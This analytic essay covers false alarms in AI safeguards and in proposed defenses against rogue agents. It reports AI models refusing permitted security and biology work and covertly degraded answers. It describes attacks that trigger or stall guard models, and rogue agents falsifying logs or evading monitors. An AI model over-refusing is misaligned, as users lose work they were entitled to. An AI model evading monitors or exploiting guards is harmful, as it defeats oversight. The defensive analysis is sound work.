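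Eleven years later, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to antivirus software in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*. They developed an automatic way to find the byte patterns that an antivirus product treats as signs of malware. An attacker who knows such a pattern may be able to get it into a victim's harmless files, causing the antivirus program to attack them. The hospital's scheduling agent had the same weakness when it logged a message full of suspicious commands. Less simplistic patterns would make this harder, for example if the defense required evidence that a file was a program and not just a log that mentioned one.

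*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) tested a new version of the attack, in which an attacker makes a language model's safeguard reject legitimate requests. The attacker either adds specially chosen text to the victim's prompts or corrupts the data used to fine-tune the safeguard. Both methods worked in a range of local experiments on public data and were hard to notice. According to the paper, users can remove the threat by inspecting their own software and configuration files, although they would first have to suspect that the refusals were not ordinary mistakes.

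Agents may be easier to disrupt in this way because they read so much text written by other people. In the setup Liu studied, a flagged tool result either disappears or stops the task. Anyone who can edit a calendar entry could write an obvious injection into it and halt every task that reads the calendar. The detector would be correct to flag the entry, so improving its accuracy would make the disruption more reliable. Removing only the suspicious passage would help, as long as the agent could finish its work without that passage.

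A milder response to an alarm can also give attackers a way in. paddo quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, in which safeguards passed many suspicious requests to an older Claude model. When one strong automated attacker was tested, every successful attack came through a fallback model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fallback, which received the requests that looked most dangerous. Still, the result resembles what Yudkowsky feared, that sealed-off sections would be easier to attack. It also suggests that developers should test a fallback as thoroughly as the system it replaces.

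The newest attacks can disrupt a system without causing a false alarm. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), researchers planted text that made a guard model reason at extreme length, which slowed agents by a factor of up to 148. When several agents shared one guard, a single planted document could occupy it and leave the other agents waiting. Separate guards would limit the disruption but cost more to run. An operator could also limit how long each check may run, but approving actions when time runs out would let an attacker through, and refusing them would still stop the agents' work, as the attacker intended.

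## Field evidence on legitimate users and agents that are blocked

Outside controlled tests, nobody knows in advance which cases are harmless. Most of the public evidence about wrongful blocking comes from people who complained and from figures that companies chose to release. It shows what kinds of people and programs the filters stop and what those blocked can do about it, but it can't give a reliable false positive rate.

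### Researchers stopped by misuse filters

In April 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers record changes to their code. Helton (2026) recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that the tool returned an error that classed the request as forbidden cyber content and linked to a form to request an exemption. Users filed more than 30 such complaints about Claude Code that month, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The complaints involved structural biology, teaching material on cybersecurity, and prompts in Russian.

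Claude Fable 5 drew similar complaints in June. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the security expert Matt Suiche objected that Fable treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and passed it to a weaker model. He suspected that certain keywords set off the filter. Anthropic uses trained classifiers rather than a keyword list, but a classifier can also learn to rely too heavily on particular words.

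Biologists have also been refused help. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, acts on cell membranes and why it works best in salty conditions. Laboratories use saponin to burst the human cells in a patient's sample so that they can remove the human DNA and sequence what remains. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Quick, who wrote the question and graded the answers, scored Opus 5 at 75 percent and two of the open models, at their highest effort setting, at 85 percent, and one of those two answers cost five cents.

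This refusal probably prevented no harm, since an attacker could have got an equally good answer elsewhere. But it was a single question, and Anthropic designed its biology filters mainly to withhold help that people can't find elsewhere. Constantinides also found the filters inconsistent. In the same week that Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of a DNA sequence), it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. This inconsistency makes the filters harder for a laboratory to plan around than ones that always block the same topics.

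Anthropic's August update helped patients and students more than professional biologists. Far more questions about symptoms and lab results now go through, but Anthropic kept sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. It acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

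Sometimes even the company can't tell whether a block was a mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic described about 35 research efforts that it had identified as worrying over a 30-day period, as McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The people in its five case studies were working scientists who had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has a reason to hide even if the research is innocent, though disguising the research itself is more suspicious.

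### Verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic both let some people verify their identity to get looser filters. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

If verified users rarely send malicious requests, an alarm is much weaker evidence against them, and a filter should need more evidence before it blocks one. Suppose a filter flags 90 percent of malicious requests for hacking help and 5 percent of harmless ones. If one request in 100 is malicious, about 15 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one request in 10,000 from verified users is malicious, about 0.2 percent of the alarms about them are correct.

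Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which the company introduced in October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests and writing attack tools | Organizations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
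| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. To qualify for the Red Team tier, a small testing firm that has neither a recognized accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a vulnerability needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A talented tester who works alone may be as trustworthy as the staff of a large firm and still not qualify.

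AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports a favorable early experience with the program. Claude blocked the newsletter's author, and Anthropic approved the author's application within three hours. The author inferred that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to an organization, such as published research, conference talks or named vulnerabilities. If so, the program works best for people who already have a reputation.

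OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a login, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. These requirements make sense because a thief who took over a verified account would also get its looser filters.

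A verification program should prevent mistaken blocks, so its breakdown is a failure of restraint. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that OpenAI had refused to verify them even though the ID check succeeded, while Anthropic had verified them instantly. OpenAI's support staff replied that they had no way to escalate the case. In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, researchers whom OpenAI had previously approved reported that they could not get back in. Forum posts can't show how common this is, and some of these applicants may have been ineligible for reasons they didn't know about.

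Anthropic warns approved members that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows. An organization that exceeds the Red Team tier's limit of 75 people can also lose the program's access in every workspace until it removes the extra users, so adding one person too many could interrupt the work of the other 75.

Biologists have fewer options than security researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards create high friction for some biologists, but the program is offered only to select institutions with service agreements. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* likewise invites vetted organizations. As of September, Anthropic had enrolled the first members of its own life sciences program and planned to expand it, but its Mythos 5.1 model was available only to a set of US organizations.

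### Account bans and appeals

A ban can cut a user off entirely, which is more serious than the time lost to a refused request. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many people appeal and how often it reverses a ban. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with those from two earlier editions, for late 2024 and late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
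|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The larger share of successful appeals may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban, but reviewers could also have become more lenient, or the company could have been banning a different mix of accounts. Anthropic bans people for creating accounts in countries it doesn't serve as well as for dangerous requests.

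If every reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But it could be above 42,000, because some innocent people give up and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal.

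Converting either number into a false positive rate would require knowing how many legitimate accounts there were. If there were 100 million, for example, 42,000 wrongful bans would be 0.04 percent of them and 1.2 million would be 1.2 percent. Anthropic could narrow the range with little effort by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. If reviewers found 20 mistakes among 1,000 such bans, then probably between 1 and 3 percent of all unappealed bans were mistakes, or roughly 110,000 to 330,000 accounts.

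These figures also leave out blocked requests, which are probably far more common than wrongful bans. People often rephrase a blocked request or switch to another model without telling anyone, and sometimes they may not know that anything happened. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to make the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologized and made these interventions visible (Willison, 2026; Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers who received worse answers might have concluded that the model was bad at the task, and they couldn't appeal a restriction they hadn't noticed.

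Public complaints have the opposite problem, because some may come from people the filter was right to block. They also overrepresent users with blogs, followers or friends in the press. Companies could correct for both problems by publishing how many requests they block and having outside experts judge a random sample. They have mostly published only relative improvements.

### How websites decide which agents to admit

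Websites may also filter the agents that visit them. Sites have long received automated visitors, such as the programs that collect pages for search engines, and many hire a bot-management service to sort them. The usual ways to identify these visitors are unreliable. A program can state its name in a user-agent string, a line of text that any other program can copy. A site can check the visitor's network address against a list, but companies that rent computers in the cloud share and exchange addresses. An agent could agree on a password with every site it visits, but this quickly becomes unmanageable.

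Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with cryptographic signatures. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google describe it in a draft standard from June 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). It uses a pair of keys, a private one that creates signatures and a public one that checks them. A typical visit goes like this:

1. The agent's operator creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address.
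2. Before requesting a page, the agent signs part of the request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site, so nobody can reuse it on a different site, and the times at which the signature begins and ends. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours.
3. The agent sends the request with its signature and, usually, the address where the site can find the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts or signed them with another key.
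5. If the agent included a random number in the signature, the site can also check that it hasn't seen that number before. This stops an eavesdropper from sending the same signed request again.
6. The site decides what to do with the visitor.

A signature on an agent's request proves only that someone with the private key signed it. Meunier and Major state that even several signatures on one request do not in themselves express authorization or consent. They also warn that if a site can't fetch the public key, it can't confirm the agent's identity, but this doesn't show that the agent is malicious. A site that blocks every unconfirmed agent would turn away legitimate ones whenever the server holding their keys went down.

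Cloudflare, which uses Web Bot Auth, distinguishes verified bots, which work for one company, from signed agents, which act for whichever person is using them, for example by booking a flight. Neither label guarantees access to a site. Agent Community, a group that favors open standards for agents, points out that Cloudflare considers the signature along with its bot scores and other rules, and lets site owners challenge signed traffic.

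Adoption is growing but incomplete. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* lists Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Akamai among the services that support the signatures, and OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus among the operators that sign. The scheme is less suited to open-source agents. Thousands of people may run the same program on their own laptops, and if its author put a private key in the code, anyone could copy the key and impersonate all of them. Each user could instead create and publish their own key, but most websites would have no reason to trust a key they had never seen. Sites will therefore probably find it easiest to recognize agents from large companies, whether or not those agents behave better.

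### Amazon and Perplexity

Even if a site could identify every agent perfectly, the question of who has the right to admit one would remain. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been litigating this question. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. According to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

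Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

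In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains the court's reasoning that the user, helped by Perplexity's tool, is the one who accesses Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published that account, had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the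 court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In Amazon's case over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court was considering a temporary ban under two laws, and it limited its decision to the facts before it, leaving open whether agents might be liable under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network. Rijo's (2026) conclusion in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute lets retailers bar such agents therefore goes further than the ruling. The decision also doesn't require Amazon to let the agent in, and Amazon can still try to block it by technical means.

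The two courts largely disagreed about whose permission counts, and a defense's error rate also depends on the answer. If Amazon's filters stopped the assistant 1,000 times, Amazon could count every block as correct, while the shoppers could count them all as false alarms. A published false positive rate means little unless the publisher explains who decided which agents were legitimate.

Comet's assistant was doing what its user asked, so it was not a rogue AI, even if Amazon had good reasons to keep it out. Amazon could refuse it access without reporting it as rogue. If Amazon did report it to a shared defense that deletes rogue agents everywhere, a commercial dispute would cause an autoimmune failure, with the defense deleting a legitimate agent from other people's computers.

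The dispute also shows why some legitimate agents may avoid identifying themselves. If sites use identification mainly to exclude agents, honest operators benefit from not identifying their agents, and more of the anonymous traffic is legitimate. A defense that treats anonymity as a sign of danger would then make more mistakes.

### Rogue agents with valid identities

Web Bot Auth would not have helped a defense tell whether the hospital's scheduling agent had gone rogue, because the agent would have signed its requests with the same key either way. Valid credentials can hide at least three different problems, and each needs a different response.

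One possibility is that a prompt injection in an email has hijacked the scheduling agent. The model and the key are unchanged, so the hospital can stop the current task, remove the email and restart the agent. It would also have to check whether other agents had read the email, but deleting every agent that uses the same model would do a great deal of harm for little benefit.

A thief might instead steal the private key and use it to sign requests from a different program. Meunier and Major advise the operator to stop using the key, warn the affected sites and create a new one. Revoking the key also cuts off every legitimate agent that shares it, so a hospital with 500 agents on one key would have to interrupt all 500 to stop one thief. Giving each agent its own key would limit the interruption to one agent.

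The hardest case is an agent that goes rogue without an outside attacker. Thousands of legitimate agents may run on the same model, and the defense may not know whether they will go rogue too. If the fault appears only in rare situations, removing all of them would mostly destroy agents that would never have misbehaved. But waiting could do more harm than removing them if the rogue agent can persuade the others to join it.

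All of these agents resemble cancer or infected cells more than a foreign microbe, because they began as part of the self. An infected cell still carries the body's own genes, and killer T cells recognize it by the viral fragments on its surface. The AI equivalent would be an agent that lets the defense see its recent instructions, plans and actions. Some viruses reduce what an infected cell displays, and a rogue agent could likewise falsify its records, so the hospital should store them where the agent can't change them. The defense would still read patient data that passes through the agent, which creates a privacy risk.

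### Judging by identity, behavior or harm

A defense can judge an agent by who runs it, by what it does, or by the damage that follows, and each approach leads to its own kinds of mistakes.

| Basis | Whom it wrongly blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unregistered open-source agents, small developers, people who can't pass an ID check | Hijacked agents, stolen keys, rogue agents running a trusted model |
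| Behavior | Security researchers, biologists, agents doing unusual but legitimate work | Rogue agents that imitate ordinary work |
| Harm | Innocent agents that were active when the damage occurred | Attacks that haven't yet done visible damage |

Judging by identity is fast and predictable, but it can exclude whole groups at once. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1, nearly three weeks later. The cause was a legal order, not a mistaken detector, but operators of a defense against rogue AI could face the same choice if they learned that some agents running a popular model were dangerous and couldn't tell which.

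Judging by behavior is fairer to newcomers, since an agent from a small developer can pass by acting normally. But it can wrongly block people whose honest work looks like an attack, such as security researchers who study how to break into systems. Verifying who these researchers are may help more than examining their requests more closely. This is the strongest argument for verified-access programs, despite their gaps.

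A defense that waited for evidence of harm would not have blocked Helton, whose question about git hooks damaged nothing. This approach is a form of Matzinger's danger theory and has the same weakness, because it responds only after some damage has occurred. That may be acceptable for an agent that might send too many emails, but not for one that might help someone build a biological weapon or copy itself to thousands of machines.

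Small developers would suffer less if sites used an agent's identity to limit what it can do instead of blocking it entirely. A shop could let an unsigned agent read product pages but ask the customer to confirm a purchase. Sites could also give an unregistered agent more access over time if it did nothing alarming, although a patient rogue agent could gain access the same way. This approach would suit public websites much better than a hospital's patient records, where just reading a page can do harm.

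## Proposed defenses against rogue AI and the safeguards they include

Today's filters mostly refuse requests or close accounts. Some researchers want defenses that go much further, pursuing rogue agents across many computers and shutting them down. Most of these defenses exist only as designs, and a few officials have rehearsed for a crisis in role-playing exercises. Designs and exercises can show which mistakes people have prepared for, but not how often a working system would make them.

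Some proposals include almost no safeguards against the defense's own mistakes. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, calls for defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and responds to deviations before people know anything is wrong. Nouri worries mainly about people misusing AI, but the same systems could act against rogue agents. The plan includes testing the tools, protecting them from tampering, and helping small utilities and school systems adopt them, but it doesn't mention false alarms. Small organizations could suffer most from false alarms because they have the fewest technical staff to notice that a defense has stopped the wrong program.

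### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

The most drastic ideas come from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the nonprofit research organization RAND. It examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the government's survival. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, so its options, two of which are AI tools, are last resorts.

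Digital vermin, an idea Vermeer credits to RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on pointless calculations. This would leave less computing power for a rogue AI on the same machine, but also for every other program there. If the vermin reached the hospital, they would slow the scheduling agent and the patient records system along with any rogue. Because the vermin don't try to identify anything, this harm to the self would come from their normal operation rather than from misidentification.

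To succeed, the vermin would need to break into new systems and modify themselves fast enough to compete with the rogue AI. Ideally, they would also have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. But Vermeer suggests that the switch might be optional, because stopping the rogue AI could matter more than recovering afterwards, and because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin.

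Even a secret switch might stop working, because if the vermin modify themselves, some copies may lose it by accident. Using the switch would then remove the copies that still have it and leave the others with less competition, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria behind.

Alternatively, each copy of the vermin could shut down unless it receives a signed renewal every few hours. A rogue AI could then disable the vermin by blocking renewals, which might be easier than forging an order to stop. But if people lost contact with the vermin, the copies would shut down instead of running forever. Unlike a defense with no off switch, this design puts protecting the self ahead of continuing the attack. It would still fail in any copy that lost the shutdown instruction.

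Hunter/killer AI would also spread from machine to machine, but it would look for the rogue AI and remove it. Vermeer writes that a hunter under tight human control may be too weak to beat a rogue AI that has no such limits, while a hunter with the same freedom might itself escape control. Greater computing power could make up for the restrictions, if it makes an AI more capable. The hunter could have whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find on computers it had broken into. Releasing digital vermin as well could undo this advantage if they got into those data centers.

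Vermeer doesn't explain how the hunter would tell a rogue AI from legitimate software. This is a serious gap, because a rogue agent may run on the same model as millions of legitimate ones. The hunter would have to judge each suspect by its behavior, often on a computer it had broken into. Welchia did great damage even though its task was much easier, because all copies of Blaster were nearly identical.

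Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than the paper's other two options. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war. The other is to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the system's twelve main operators have their headquarters there. But people need the names far more than an AI does, since an AI could use the numbers directly.

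Both options could therefore do more harm to people than to the rogue AI. Vermeer says the nuclear option would make sense only if it did more damage to the AI's plans than to humanity's ability to survive and keep fighting. The same condition should apply to digital vermin.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also rehearsed a rogue AI crisis with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts. They played senior officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody in the scenario knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled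 AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further conflict, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it, so if they guessed wrong, they could lose the partner they needed most. A government that misidentifies an attacker could do far more harm than deleting the wrong agent would.

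The players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would be worth taking whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots. But isolating a data center can do needless harm if the suspicion is wrong. For example, a hospital would lose a scheduling agent that runs there, even if nothing in the data center was rogue.

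Players who feared more attacks favored more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. The cost threshold supports this when a missed attack would be very harmful. It also means that officials may be most willing to shut systems down when they know least about which ones to target. Players in all four runs wanted to disconnect only particular systems, but they had no detailed list of which ones were vulnerable. Two groups discussed the security and civil rights concerns that would arise if the government could switch off many private devices. Some players thought civilians might destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others objected that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

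The exercise is good evidence that attribution would matter, because different groups kept returning to it. It is weaker evidence about autoimmune failure, because the scenario eventually gave everyone the correct attribution, so nobody had to discover that they had been attacking the wrong target. Future runs could give some groups a false attribution and record how long they took to notice. Even if defenders knew that rogue agents had launched an attack, they would still have to find out which of the millions of agents in use were rogue.

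### The Agent-Native Immune System

One proposal, *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), does set a limit on false alarms. It would build the defense into each agent instead of sending it out to hunt. The system targets what Shen, Chang and colleagues call agent viruses, such as a false memory planted by an attacker or a misleading tool description. It also monitors changes in the agent's own goals, so it could in principle catch an agent going rogue without an attacker.

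The system responds to a new threat by creating a "vaccine", which may be a written rule or a small change to the numbers inside the model. When the agent meets something that matches the threat, the vaccine can let it pass, block it, quarantine it or raise an alert.

Before adopting a vaccine, the system tries it on a collection of harmless behaviors, in what the paper calls a thymus simulator. It then calculates

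Autoimmunity Rate = harmless behaviors blocked ÷ harmless behaviors tested

This is the vaccine's false positive rate on that collection. The system rejects the vaccine if the rate exceeds a chosen tolerance, typically between 1 and 5 percent, or if the agent's reasoning becomes noticeably less consistent with its goal. The procedure is a form of negative selection that tests vaccines instead of random detectors.

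A tolerance of 1 to 5 percent is high for an agent that does long jobs. Suppose the scheduling agent takes 50 steps to rebook a day of operations, and a vaccine has a 1 percent chance of wrongly blocking each step. If the errors are independent, about 39 percent of such jobs will have at least one step wrongly blocked. With a 5 percent chance per step, the share rises to about 92 percent.

The formula also counts only blocks, so a vaccine that quarantined every harmless action would have an Autoimmunity Rate of zero, even though the agent could get nothing done. Shen and colleagues could fix this by counting quarantines too, perhaps giving brief ones less weight.

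The result also depends on which harmless behaviors are in the collection. The simulator generates them and adds more as the agent works, which should improve the test over time. But the hospital's collection might not include a night when a surgeon fell ill. If a rogue agent's misbehavior entered the collection as harmless, the simulator would reject vaccines that blocked it, much as LISYS learned to tolerate attacks that happened regularly.

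In Shen and colleagues' procedure, no person approves a vaccine. Once a vaccine passes the test, the system installs it, sends it to other agents, and then monitors how well it works. A faulty vaccine could therefore reach many agents before anyone saw its effects, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Trying each vaccine on a few agents first would reduce this risk.

The system has better ways to stop a defense. Vaccines that agents share carry a version number and an expiry time, and the system can remove some kinds without restarting the model. Each shared vaccine also has a signature that identifies its source, but this doesn't prove that the vaccine is harmless.

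Another safeguard could backfire. The system gives each agent a health score and measures the stability of the whole group as

stability = 1 − (standard deviation of the scores ÷ average score)

If stability falls too low, the system produces vaccines faster. Suppose every agent has a score of 0.9 and stability is 1. If a bad vaccine lowers half of the scores to 0.5, stability falls to about 0.71, and the system may respond with more vaccines even though a vaccine caused the damage. If the bad vaccine instead lowers every score to 0.5, the damage is worse, but stability stays at 1 because the scores are still equal.

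Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run large-scale experiments to measure the Autoimmunity Rate, the speed of the response or how quickly attackers get around it. Their 1 to 5 percent is therefore a target, and the system's real error rate is unknown. They also say that methods for choosing the tolerance are underdeveloped, and that it is unclear who would be responsible if the defense wrongly "killed" a harmless operation.

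### An immune system for a society of agents

*AI Immune System (AIS)*, from the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), proposes a broader plan in which AI agents police one another. The worldwide system is meant to detect and neutralize dangerous agents within 15 to 30 seconds. Sensors would compare each agent's behavior with an established baseline and track changes to its code. Local monitors could slow or isolate a suspicious agent and would pass harder cases to regional centers, where many computers would vote on what to do.

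The main argument for this plan is speed. ALIGN's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* gives the example of an error that spreads through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice it after ten minutes and can act only after thirty. Supporters concede that AI monitors would make mistakes and miss some threats, but argue that an imperfect immune system is far better than none. Kurzweil answered Joy the same way. This is a good argument against leaving agents unmonitored, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a defense that isolates suspected agents and one that deletes them.

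ALIGN argues that a rogue agent could deceive one monitor but would find it exponentially harder to deceive a network of them. This holds only if the monitors make different mistakes. If most of them run on the same model, even a unanimous vote to isolate an agent would be weak evidence that it is rogue.

The plan is also unusual in letting AI systems eventually decide what counts as dangerous. ALIGN argues that rules imposed by people will fail as AI systems learn to get around them. It suggests that stable standards could instead emerge from interactions among AI systems, which people would try to influence. It acknowledges that humanity might not find those standards acceptable. Just as a body's immune system protects that body, an immune system run by agents might come to protect the agents' society and treat some human wishes as deviant. An agent that loyally followed its owner's unusual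 instructions could then be at risk.

ALIGN's supporters have discussed this difficulty. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a panel in Tokyo where Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the data science company bitgrit, asked how to judge deviation in a society of AIs with different beliefs. Hiroshi Yamakawa, whose manifesto inspired the project, replied that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need rules that let different value systems coexist. His answer is reasonable but doesn't say who would write the rules, which a defense that acts in 30 seconds needs beforehand.

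ALIGN sets a target for speed but none for false alarms. In its first practical test, participants have to distinguish collusion from harmless cooperation in conversations between AI agents that assess insurance claims. If the organizers publish how often participants accuse harmless agents, that will provide a false positive rate for one narrow task.

### Why defensive agents may lack an immune cell's privileges

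Other defenses might also attack defensive agents. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax warns about agents that consist of a few text files and use an outside language model to think. Copying these files is enough to spread such an agent, and is much easier than stealing a whole model. Since anyone could start one, releasing friendly versions to hunt the harmful ones might seem easy.

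The body feeds immune cells, and other cells recognize and work with them. A friendly agent that breaks into computers, copies itself and resists removal has no such support. Ordinary security software could justifiably treat it as rogue, and two countries' friendly agents might attack each other. It would also have to compete with rogues that devote all their effort to spreading. Its copies might change in harmful ways, much as immune cells can turn cancerous in leukemia.

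Cloud companies could supply defensive agents with computing power and deny it to rogues. A trusted organization could sign the defenders' credentials for a few hours at a time, and each agent would shut down when its credentials expired. Anyone who stole the signing key could make rogue agents look like defenders, so short expiry times would matter.

Companies that rent out computers and language models can already see unusual activity and suspend an account without breaking into anything, so they seem better placed to defend against rogue AI agents than a program that roams the internet. They would still make mistakes, because a company launching a new product might rent servers, open accounts and move files, just as an agent copying itself might.

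### Slowing, isolating, revoking and deleting

A false alarm does much less harm if the defense can undo its response. The table compares four responses, from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | What a rogue agent could still do | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Slow it down | Everything, but more slowly | Remove the delay |
| Isolate it | Use only what is on its own machine | Reconnect it and catch up on missed work |
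| Revoke its access | Use stolen passwords or other accounts | Issue new keys to every agent that shared the old one |
| Delete it | Continue through copies elsewhere | Restore a backup, if there is one, and find out what the agent left unfinished |

pH showed that a defense can increase a delay gradually, but slowing alone did not stop every attack. Isolation is often a better compromise. It can stop an agent from spreading and keeps it available for study. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to capture and analyze copies of the rogue AI to learn where it had come from, and a defense that deleted every copy on sight would destroy that evidence. It would also destroy the evidence that an agent had been innocent.

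Isolation is also closer to practical use than hunter/killer AI. In September 2026, Nvidia announced an open-source platform for monitoring and potentially quarantining AI agents, with more than 100 other companies involved (Bomey and Sabin, 2026, *The future is AI vs. AI*).

A response that is easy to reverse on a computer may have lasting effects elsewhere. Reconnecting the scheduling agent takes seconds, but patients who missed their operations overnight may already have suffered. The hospital therefore needs staff or a simpler program that can take over while the agent is isolated. It also has to isolate the agent using something the agent can't control, such as the network equipment, because a rogue agent that controls its own machine might reconnect itself.

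### When a person can supply the second signal

Human approval is the most obvious form of co-stimulation for a counter-rogue defense. It works best if the person has evidence that the detector lacks. A technician who sees only the detector's score and an "approve" button has no new information about the scheduling agent, but could get some by phoning the operating rooms and learning, for example, that a surgeon is ill.

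A rogue AI can act too quickly for a person to approve every defensive action, but some actions can wait. Suppose a rogue agent and its copies each make a new copy once a minute. If the defense waits ten minutes for permission to do anything, there will be 1,024 agents. If it isolates the first agent immediately and waits ten minutes for permission to delete it, there will still be only one. A defense can therefore often take the reversible step without approval and leave the irreversible one to a person.

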